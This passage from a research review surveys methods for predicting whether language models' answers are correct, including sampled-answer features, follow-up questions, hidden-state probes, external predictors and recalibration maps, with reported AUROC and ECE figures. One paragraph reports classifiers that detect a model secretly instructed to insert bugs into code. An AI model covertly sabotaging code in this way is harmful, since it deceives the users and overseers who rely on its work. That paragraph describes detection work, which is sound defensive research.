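The first five methods each produce five answers and compute two features from them: the number of distinct meanings and the average word overlap between the answers. To count meanings, a second language model, trained to recognise when one statement follows from another, groups two answers together if each implies the other. If the question asks which country Normandy is in, based on a passage about the Normans, the answers "France", "Denmark", "Iceland" and "Norway" would count as four meanings. The sixth method has one feature, the highest probability of a contradiction over several random splits of the answer.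 It needs an answer of several sentences, so it was of little use on question-answering tests where most prompts asked for fewer than five words.

Pedapati and colleagues combined the features in a logistic regression. For each dataset and target model, they fitted it to 1,000 graded answers and tested it on the rest, about 6,800 to 9,600 answers for question answering. They used four question-answering datasets, two of which supplied a passage to read, and four target models (Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Flan-UL2 and GPT-4). AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96 across the 16 combinations, and ECE was between 0.01 and 0.06. The predictor did much worse on two sets of news summaries by older, specialised models, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.77 and an ECE of up to 0.20.

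On question answering, the predictor had a higher AUROC than every other method in all 16 combinations. For Mistral's answers to SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the next best method. The other methods included the models' own stated confidence and counts of distinct meanings among answers to an unchanged prompt. Giving these methods as many calls as the predictor barely changed their results, so the predictor's advantage didn't come simply from making more calls.

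The 1,000 labels may account for much of the lower ECE, since the rival methods don't fit a predictor to graded answers. The labels alone can't explain the higher AUROC, because fitting a logistic curve to one score leaves the ranking unchanged, so that gain requires several features. Among these, word overlap between repeated answers to the unchanged prompt had the largest weight on two of the four datasets for every target model. On SQuAD, the most useful feature came from reordering the sentences.

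Pedapati and colleagues graded answers crudely, counting one as correct if its word overlap with the reference was above 0.3. Word overlap between answers was also one of the predictor's features, so a flaw in the measure could make the predictor look better than it is. They repeated the summary experiments with GPT-4 as the judge and got similar results, but did not report this check for question answering.

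### Applying one model's predictor to another

On a given dataset, the same kinds of features had large weights for different target models. Pedapati and colleagues therefore tested the predictor fitted to one model's answers on another model's answers, without refitting. In 46 of the 48 comparisons on question answering, the AUROC was no more than 0.05 below that of the predictor fitted to the new model. On TriviaQA, a predictor fitted to Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.95 on GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4's own predictor. The largest drop was on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, where the predictor fitted to Llama 2 scored 0.79 on Flan-UL2's answers, compared with 0.87 for Flan-UL2's own predictor.

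These features may transfer well between models because they have a common scale. Three different meanings among five answers indicate disagreement in any model, whereas a token probability of 0.9 may mean quite different things in two models that were trained differently.

Pedapati and colleagues suggest that one predictor could work for many models. Their results support this for ranking answers on a familiar dataset, but they report no ECE for the transferred predictors. A predictor fitted to a weak model could rank GPT-4's answers well and still assign probabilities that are far too low. The transfer results therefore do not show that recalibration can be skipped when the target model changes.

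### Asking follow-up questions

A predictor can use a model's responses to follow-up questions about its answer, instead of repeated answers to the original question. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) uses about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of them. For each question, the probability that the target model assigns to "yes" is one feature. Other features are the model's stated confidence before and after it sees its answer and, where the choice of answers is fixed, the probability of each option. A linear predictor learns from graded answers how to weight all these features.

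The questions don't have to be about correctness; one is whether the model's responses are free from bias. The predictor can use the probability of "yes" if it tends to be a little lower after wrong answers, whether or not the reply is true.

On reasoning tasks, the combined questions did much better than a single question about confidence. The table gives the AUROC for GSM8K mathematics problems and CodeContests programming problems.

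| Task and target model | Confidence after answering | Agreement in meaning across samples | All follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| CodeContests, GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The third column uses semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. It nearly matched the follow-up questions for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K but was close to chance in the other three cases. These AUROCs show that the follow-up answers help rank the target model's answers, but they don't measure whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated.

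Follow-up answers also contain information about which model is answering and under what instructions. Sam and colleagues trained classifiers on the same kind of features to detect whether a model had a hidden instruction to put bugs into code. The classifiers were right 99% of the time for GPT-3.5 and every time for GPT-4o mini. Other classifiers could tell models of different sizes apart. These differences between models could mislead a correctness predictor after the model is updated, although Sam and colleagues report that their predictors transferred well to other model sizes and datasets. The same differences could help a user notice that a provider has changed the model behind an interface.

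### One pass or many calls

The methods differ most in how much extra generation they need for each answer.

| Features | Generation per answer | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | None beyond the answer itself | Required |
| Entropy statistics | None beyond the answer itself | Required, for the top 20 tokens |
| Perturbed prompts | 25 answers, or 15 in a cheaper version | Not required |
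| Follow-up questions | About 50 one-word replies | Required, or replaced by repeated sampling |

Pedapati and colleagues found that generating three answers per method instead of five lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. Even with three, a system that normally makes one call would make about 15 and also have to compare the answers' meanings. The cost may be acceptable for short trivia answers, but when a reasoning model generates thousands of tokens per answer, the money may be better spent on sending the question to a stronger model.

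The follow-up questions add little delay because they need very little generation and the calls can run in parallel. But each call must process the question and answer again unless the provider caches that computation. Without log-probabilities, the user must estimate each "yes" probability by sampling. Ten samples per question give a standard error of about 0.09 when the true probability is 0.9, and 50 questions then require 500 replies. Sam and colleagues prove that the fitted weights approach the correct ones as the numbers of graded answers and samples grow, provided the number of samples grows fast enough. In their experiments, predictors fitted to sampled estimates performed about as well as those fitted to the true probabilities.

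The published AUROCs don't show which method is worth the computation it requires, because the studies used different target models, questions and grading. For a model that returns log-probabilities, the summed log-probability is a sensible baseline because it takes almost no extra computation.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

Fewer of the strongest commercial models now return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have a "none" setting, so they can return log-probabilities only when they answer without reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol, like GPT-6 Astra, has no "none" setting, so it can't return them at all. The changelog's November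 entry on GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log-probabilities.

When reasoning is on, developers must also remove the settings that control randomness. They can still ask the model the same question several times, but they can't adjust how much the answers vary or reproduce the decoding methods that Pedapati and colleagues used.

Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users have since reported losing them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned log-probabilities until that day, but now gave an error message that the feature "is not supported for this model". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on the same forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini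 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, describes a newer Google interface that lacks the relevant settings. These are users' observations of particular models and don't establish Google's policy.

People who run open-weight models themselves don't depend on a provider for log-probabilities, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro got theirs this way. Their method was meant to work with closed models too, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't return the data the method needs. A model update can therefore disable a predictor. If an application reads log-probabilities from GPT-6 Sol with reasoning turned off, moving to GPT-6.1 Sol would remove the predictor's inputs, and recalibration could not replace them.

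## Experiments comparing simple predictors with text-reading models and hidden-state probes

A difficulty rating or a summed log-probability reduces an answer to very few numbers. A predictor can use much more information if it takes as input the full text of the answer or the hidden states the target model computed while generating it.

### Eight scores for one small model's answers

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared both kinds of predictor with simpler scores. The target model, Gemma 2 2B, is an open model with 2 billion parameters. It answered 88,086 training questions and 10,705 validation questions, and got 81% of the validation questions right. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is a short span of a supplied passage. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which has multiple-choice questions about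 common misconceptions.

The hidden-state probe is a logistic regression on the final layer's activations at the last token. A token's activations can't depend on the text after it, so only the last position can combine information from the passage, the question and the whole answer. The probe has an intercept and 2,304 weights, one for each number in the activation vector. Fitting it to stored activations took less than two minutes.

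The text-embedding predictors need no access to the target model. An encoder turns the passage, the question and the answer into three embeddings, and a classifier predicts correctness from all three. Together the embeddings have 2,304 numbers, as does the probe's input, so the logistic version has the same number of parameters as the probe.

Four other scores used no graded answers:

- the average log-probability of the answer's tokens
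- the confidence that Gemma stated along with its answer
- the probability Gemma gave when asked, in a separate call, to grade the answer
- the output of Laya, an open model built to return probabilities for questions with fixed options

| Score | AUROC | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 62.1% |
| Embeddings, random forest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 22.7% |
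| Embeddings, XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.008 | 17.8% |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 9.0% |
| Answer log-probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Gemma grading its own answer | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Gemma's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.0% |

The log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.80 only when Alves and Vermeersch averaged it over just the answer. Gemma's output also contained formatting and a sentence of explanation, which made up four fifths of the tokens. Averaging over the whole output lowered the AUROC to 0.64.

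Before recalibration, the scores that ranked answers worst had the lowest ECE. Gemma's stated confidence took only eight distinct values across the validation answers, most of them near the base rate, so its ECE was low although it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The probe's Brier score was 0.16, no better than a constant forecast of the base rate, because its calibration error cancelled out its good ranking. Platt scaling brought every ECE down to 0.02 or less without changing the rankings. The probe then had the lowest Brier score, at 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the embeddings and the log-probability and between 0.13 and 0.15 for the rest.

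The probe's probabilities were too low for two reasons unrelated to its features. Alves and Vermeersch used class weights that counted each correct answer about a third as much as each wrong one, which lowered the predictions. Training questions also had one reference answer each, while validation questions had 1.7 on average, so an equally good answer was more likely to be marked correct in validation. Grading the validation answers against a single reference cut the probe's reliability term by about half.

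### A small gain in AUROC, a large gain in coverage

The probe's AUROC was only 0.08 higher than the embeddings', but at 95% accuracy it covered almost three times as many answers. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on the number of errors among the top-ranked answers. At a 90% target, the probe covered 85.5% of answers and the embeddings about 75%. At a 97% target, the probe still covered 38.2%, and no other score covered more than 8.4%.

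With the 95% target, the probe would send 37.9% of answers to reviewers, and 43% of those would be wrong. The random forest would send 77.3%, and 24% of those would be wrong.

Alves and Vermeersch had chosen these thresholds on the same answers they used to measure coverage, so they repeated the test with held-out answers. The probe's coverage at 95% accuracy barely changed, at 61.9%. The logistic embedding predictor was less dependable, as a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy gave 94.2% on held-out answers, almost doubling the intended 3% error rate.

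### Results on unseen datasets

The probe still performed best on six question-answering datasets that Alves and Vermeersch had not used for training, all of which supplied a passage. Its AUROC averaged 0.82, compared with 0.73 for both the embeddings and the answer log-probability. Its coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%, even though Alves and Vermeersch chose a new threshold using labels from the new datasets. No other score covered more than 0.4%. Gemma answered only 65% of these questions correctly, which would lower coverage even if the ranking were equally good. The experiment can't separate this effect from the change in the scores.

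With the old threshold of 0.5, the probe accepted 94% of the correct answers on RelationExtraction, a dataset of simple factual questions, but only 21% on TextbookQA, which uses passages from school science books. Its AUROC on TextbookQA was still 0.82, so it ranked answers well even though most correct ones scored below the threshold. A new recalibration map could fix that.

The study's main weakness is its narrow scope. All the results come from one small model, compressed to 4-bit precision, and almost all concern finding a span in a passage. TruthfulQA contributed only 164 validation answers, on which the probe's AUROC was 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70) and Gemma's grading of its own answers scored 0.66. A larger model might be much better at grading answers. Both authors work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and their code isn't public.

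The embedding predictors also had a disadvantage unrelated to access to the target model. The encoder processes the passage, the question and the answer separately, so no embedding can represent whether the passage supports the answer. Logistic regression can only add the three embeddings' contributions, and even a random forest would struggle to reconstruct the comparison between passage and answer. A language model that reads all three texts together can compare them directly.

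### A language model trained on eight models' answers

Xiao and colleagues built a predictor of this kind by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on eight language models' graded answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The eight models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each training example contained the question, the full written response and the name of the model that wrote it. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each target model on that model's answers alone, keeping the total number of examples and training steps the same.

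The shared predictor judged answers from all eight models more accurately than the specialised predictors did, by 2.2 percentage points on average. Its AUROC was also 0.04 higher on average, and its calibration was about the same. Errors from one model evidently help a predictor recognise errors from another. When Xiao and colleagues removed the model's name from a version that saw only the question and the chosen letter, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847.

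They also tested the shared predictor on Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model whose answers were not in the predictor's training data. The predictor's ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence, measured as the probability of "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The two were much closer at ranking answers, with AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.861. Since Qwen3-32B's confidence had not been fitted to any graded answers, a recalibration map might have closed much of the calibration gap. Recalibration would not have been enough for Llama 3 70B, whose own confidence ranked answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.85 for the shared predictor.

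Moving to a new dataset affected calibration far more than ranking. On TriviaQA, the predictor trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.105, while a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself had an AUROC of 0.895 and an ECE of 0.023. Xiao and colleagues then lowered the MMLU-trained predictor's ECE to 0.031 by fitting a spline map to 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers.

Developers who can't fine-tune a model can put graded examples in its prompt. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five similar questions with graded answers, its accuracy at judging Gemma 3 27B's answers rose from 80.7% to 83.3%, and its ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. Qwen3-8B did not benefit. The method takes about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with an eighth of a second for the fine-tuned predictor.

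### What the answer adds to the question

These experiments also measure how much worse a predictor performs when it runs before the target model answers. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. One version received only the question, and the other also received the response. The table gives the AUROC.

| Predictor | Target model | Question only | Question and response |
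|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Including the response improved predictions in every case, by 0.04 to 0.12. It helped most when Qwen2.5-72B, the more accurate of the two on MMLU, predicted whether Llama's answers were correct. A predictor that can answer the question correctly can detect a wrong answer directly, while a weaker one relies more on the question's difficulty and the response's style.

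### An external predictor for commercial models

A predictor that needs only text can also be used on models whose providers reveal neither hidden states nor log-probabilities. An early example, APRICOT (2024), is an auxiliary model trained to predict one language model's confidence from its inputs and outputs. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to many target models and to questions with images.

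Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes text and images, on 32,419 graded responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Strong models make few mistakes on standard tests, so the researchers looked for benchmarks on which those models get 20% to 80% of questions right. Eleven of the 20 they chose include images. A version with 0.8 billion parameters ranked answers almost as well, with 99% of the larger model's AUROC.

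The comparison with stated confidence used 1,953 held-out answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B.

| Score | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

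Pinocchio was better calibrated than the raw stated confidence but worse than the recalibrated versions. It had a better Brier score because it ranked answers better. About half the answers were correct, so a constant forecast of 50% would score about 0.25, and recalibrated stated confidence barely improved on that. Hayes and colleagues did not collect stated confidence for the newer models, such as GPT-5.6, so the comparison doesn't show whether those models state their confidence more accurately. Pinocchio itself did about as well on the four newest models in its training set, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.86. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 on 13 models outside that set.

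Some of Pinocchio's AUROC comes from labels identifying the model and benchmark for each answer. Without those labels, the AUROC fell to 0.813. Within single benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.79 and ranged from 0.56 on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, to 0.96 on LiveBench. When Hayes and colleagues used Pinocchio to judge individual steps in a chain of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

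### A test on questions where models disagree

To check whether Pinocchio does more than estimate question difficulty, Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly, and calculated AUROC separately for each one. A predictor that uses only the question would score 0.5, while Pinocchio averaged 0.73.

Pinocchio also receives the model's name, so it could have achieved that result by giving higher scores to the stronger model rather than by judging the content of the answers. To test this, the researchers attached one model's answer to another model's name. Pinocchio's scores still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71. An answer's style might still reveal which model wrote it, but Pinocchio doesn't depend on obvious expressions of doubt, since removing or inserting phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" changed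 the AUROC by less than 0.02.

### Do models have private knowledge of their own correctness?

The success of external predictors raises the question of whether access to the target model improves prediction. A hidden-state probe may work because the activations reflect something specific to that model, such as whether it recalled a fact. It may also work because the activations summarize well how difficult the question is, which another model's activations could do equally well. Researchers call the first kind of information privileged or private knowledge. If it is substantial, a predictor that uses only text will always miss part of the signal.

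Xiao and colleagues argue that models have little special knowledge of whether their own answers are correct. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness better than Llama did, whether or not the predictor was given the response. Without fine-tuning, models asked whether a response was correct also showed no consistent advantage on their own answers. Across five target models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, and its AUROC was lowest on its own. A likely reason is that a model tends to accept its own mistakes.

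The question-only results are less clear. Qwen2.5-72B beat Llama by 0.031 at predicting Qwen's correctness and by 0.006 at predicting Llama's. Each predictor therefore did relatively better on itself, which a small amount of private knowledge would explain. But with about 3,500 test questions, the 0.025 difference between the two gaps could also be chance.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reach a similar conclusion from models' statements about their own abilities. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. For every pair of models, they checked whether the one that said yes was more likely to succeed on questions where the other said no. Their measure of this relation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, averaged 0.037 on SQuAD questions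 without their passages and 0.025 on competition mathematics. Even this small effect disappeared on most benchmarks when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

An easier set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072. The effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained for long reasoning. The models with this training often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, so their confidence reflected an actual attempt. Moran and Whiting also averaged all 20 models' yes-or-no replies. This average usually predicted a model's correctness better than the model's own replies over 20 repetitions. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 using the average across models and 0.62 using its own replies.

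These results concern models' statements about themselves, and a model may contain information that it doesn't express. Moran and Whiting found some evidence of this in the text that models wrote before answering yes or no. On three of the six benchmarks, a logistic regression on simple features of that text, such as how often words like "maybe" and "wait" appeared, predicted correctness better than the yes-or-no replies did.

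### Evidence from hidden states

Hidden states often predict correctness better than a model's stated confidence does. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on TriviaQA and MMLU. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to get a next-token prediction from each layer. Random forests using these predictions had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, higher than the model's stated confidence in every case. Raw hidden states were less reliable. For Llama 3 8B, they had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.78 for the model's stated confidence.

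Neither this experiment nor the one by Alves and Vermeersch shows that the information is private, because neither included a probe fitted to a different language model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Masked by Consensus*. They gave several models the same questions and recorded each model's hidden states before it answered. For each model, they trained one logistic probe on its own states and others on the other models' states, all to predict whether that model's answer would be correct. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with three datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

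On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states rarely predicted its correctness better than external predictors did. Only Gemma's states had a clear lead on factual questions. They were also the best external predictor of the other models' correctness, so they may simply represent questions better.

### How pooled test sets can hide private knowledge

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A probe can therefore score well by predicting whether the other model will succeed.

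Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500, both are wrong on 300, only the target model is right on 100, and only the other model is right on the remaining 100. A predictor based only on whether the other model is right has an AUROC of 0.79 for the target model, even though it is wrong on all 200 questions where only one model is right.

Real private knowledge would also barely raise the pooled AUROC. Of the 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs that AUROC compares, only 100 × 100 = 10,000, about 4%, pair two questions on which the models disagree. If private knowledge raised the AUROC among those pairs from 0.50 to 0.60, the pooled AUROC would rise by 0.004, unless it also improved comparisons involving the other 800 questions.

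Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models disagreed. A model's own states now predicted its correctness better than the other models' states did on all three factual datasets. In a later version of the test that added Qwen3-32B, the advantage, averaged over layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA and less consistent on the third dataset. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts.

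They found no such advantage in mathematics. The difficulty of a mathematics problem is mostly visible in the problem itself, while whether a model knows an obscure fact depends on what that particular model retained from its training. However, one of the two mathematics datasets had only 142 to 216 disputed questions for each pair of models.

The factual signal is also weak. The reported gaps and percentages imply that a model's own states have an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed questions. These questions are hard for any probe to predict, and a user can't pick them out in advance because identifying them requires grading both models' answers. For an ordinary mix of questions, hidden states from another model of similar size are about as useful as the model's own before an answer exists.

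The results could be different for finished answers. Ashuach and colleagues gave their probes only the question, while Xiao and colleagues had models judge each other's complete responses but measured the results on pooled questions. An experiment could combine the two approaches by fitting probes to several models' hidden states after each model has read the same answer, then testing the probes where the models disagree. This would show how much of the advantage Alves and Vermeersch found is specific to the target model.

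## Experiments that test the recalibration maps

A recalibration map corrects only the scale of a score, so it should help most when the score ranks answers well but is badly scaled, and when the labels used to fit the map come from the same source as the new cases. Experiments on language models' answers and a few related tasks mostly support this.

### Spreading out probabilities near 1

Language models often give their chosen answer a probability very close to 1, and Platt scaling on the raw probability works poorly for such scores. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, although the first implies ten times the probability of error. *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2024) therefore replaces the probability p with ln(1/(1 − p)) before fitting the logistic regression.

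| Token probability p | ln(1/(1 − p)) | Logit of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Each additional nine in the probability adds 2.30 to the transformed score. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct when it gives them a probability of 0.9, 75% at 0.99 and 86% at 0.999. The odds of a correct answer double at each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, so the log-odds rise linearly with the transformed score, and a logistic regression on that score can match all three accuracies. A logistic regression on the raw probability that matched the first two would predict only 76% for the third.

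To test the transform, Zellinger and Thomson drew 50 graded MMLU answers at random, fitted the regression to them and measured its calibration on the other 1,480. Because the result depends on which 50 answers are drawn, they repeated the procedure 100 times for most models, and 500 times for the largest, and averaged the results. The transform reduced the ECE from 0.111 to 0.066 for the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters, and from 0.117 to 0.072 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

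The baseline was Platt scaling on raw probabilities, which is weaker than Platt scaling on logits. For probabilities close to 1, the transformed score is almost identical to the logit, so the result shows that a logarithmic scale helps, but not that this formula is better than the logit.

The results table may also contain an error. When the regression on transformed scores predicted that an answer was correct, it was right 79% to 80% of the time for all five Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In a later study of the same questions, these models' accuracy ranged from 43% to 85%. For the largest model, accepting every answer would therefore have given a higher share of correct answers than accepting only those the regression predicted were correct.

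The later study, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025), provides stronger evidence. It concerns cascades, which send each question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one if the small model's answer has too low a predicted probability of being correct. For each model and benchmark, Zellinger and Thomson fitted the regression on about 300 graded answers and tested it on between 517 and 1,531 others. On open-ended questions, the score was the probability that the model gave to "Y" when asked whether its own answer was true, and they applied a two-sided version of the transform to it.

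Across nine models and six benchmarks, the transform lowered the ECE in 46 of 54 cases, raised it in four and left it unchanged in four. Zellinger and Thomson report an average reduction of 28.2%, but averaging the individual results in their table gives a larger one, from 8.7 to 5.0 percentage points. For GPT-4o mini on MMLU, the ECE fell from 14.8 to 4.7 points. For the smallest Llama on GSM8K, it only fell from 13.2 to 13.1, so crowding near 1 was probably not the problem there.

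The transform has no finite value at a probability of exactly 1, which GPT-4o mini returned for 45.7% of the MMLU questions. Zellinger and Thomson gave these answers the highest finite score in the training data, so the regression assigns all of them the same probability.

Prompting can cause similar crowding. In the 2024 study, models judged their own answers to TruthfulQA questions. When they reasoned step by step first, their judgements were more accurate (79%, versus 73% without reasoning or examples), but the probabilities clustered tightly at both ends of the scale, even after the transform. The clustered probabilities were less useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

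### Platt scaling on generated code

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested Platt scaling on GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, which are now several generations old. The models wrote short Python functions, completed lines in open-source projects and repaired one-line bugs. Code counted as correct if it passed the available tests, except in one repair dataset, where it had to match the original fix exactly.

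Spiess and colleagues used six raw scores, including the average token probability, the product of the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and the length of the code. They fitted each map on four fifths of a dataset and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once.

Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. But only 18 of the 78 combinations of model, dataset and score reached a skill score of 0.05. In many of the rest, the map had moved nearly every prediction to the base rate, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". A low ECE means little in those cases, so they leave out the ECE wherever the skill score is below 0.05.

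GPT-3.5's line completions show the difference between a badly scaled score and an uninformative one. About 33% of the completions passed the tests, so forecasting that rate for every completion gave a Brier score of 0.22. Before scaling, the average token probability had a Brier score of 0.41 and the model's stated confidence had one of 0.43. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score of the average token probability to 0.20, a skill score of 0.08, but lowered that of the stated confidence only to 0.22, no better than the constant forecast.

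Asking GPT-3.5 whether its completion was correct also gave a skill score of 0 after Platt scaling. Spiess and colleagues then added five earlier completions to the prompt, each marked correct or incorrect and chosen for its similarity to the new case. The skill score rose to 0.08 before rescaling and 0.15 after. Five examples chosen at random gave no improvement. The similar examples must have helped GPT-3.5 tell correct completions from incorrect ones, which a recalibration map cannot do.

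### Newer models and badly scaled forecasts

Four more studies, all from 2026, tested recalibration on forecasts or relevance judgements rather than on graded answers. The same mathematics applies to any score with a yes-or-no outcome, but the gains may differ in size for correctness predictors.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models the results of up to 16 biology experiments and asked for the probability that a further experiment would support a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The 6,000 test cases came equally from three fields, and half the hypotheses in each field were true. A constant forecast of 0.5 scored 0.25.

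For each model and field, Igoe and colleagues fitted a Platt map on one half of the cases and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. They did the same for Ibis0, their name for three versions of Qwen3 they had trained on the task with the Brier score or the log loss.

| Model | Brier score, as stated | Brier score, Platt scaling | AUROC, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.66 |
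| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.82 |

Before Platt scaling, all four untrained models did worse than the constant forecast, although they ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Scaling lowered their Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102. It lowered the trained models' scores by only 0.001 to 0.007, because training had already corrected most of the scale. AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because the two halves of the data had slightly different maps.

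The gain also varied by field. On drug experiments, Platt scaling lowered Claude Opus 5's Brier score from 0.338 to 0.223. On genetic associations, where Claude's probabilities were already close to the observed frequencies, it lowered the score only from 0.202 to 0.197.

The untrained models mostly gave probabilities that were too low, perhaps partly because Igoe and colleagues had balanced the test set so that half the hypotheses were true, unlike in the original data. If a model's probabilities reflect a low rate of true hypotheses, they will be too low on such a set. Telling the models to start from a prior of 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse. A map fitted to the balanced cases would also be wrong for a laboratory where, say, 10% of hypotheses are true.

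Igoe and colleagues point out that the method needs representative outcomes from the same field, so it cannot be used for a new type of experiment and may fail if the data change.

### Applying a map to a different source

Spiess and colleagues tested whether a map fitted on one task works on another. For GPT-3.5, the average skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they fitted a map on one set of function-writing problems and applied it to another. When they fitted a map to the product of token probabilities on line completions and applied it to functions, the skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28, and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

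The line and function tasks differed in at least two ways. GPT-3.5 completed 33% of the lines correctly but 65% and 72% of the functions in the two sets, and that difference alone would make the predictions about 35 percentage points too low. A function also has more tokens than a line, so the product of its token probabilities is usually much smaller, and the map assigned low probabilities of correctness to small products.

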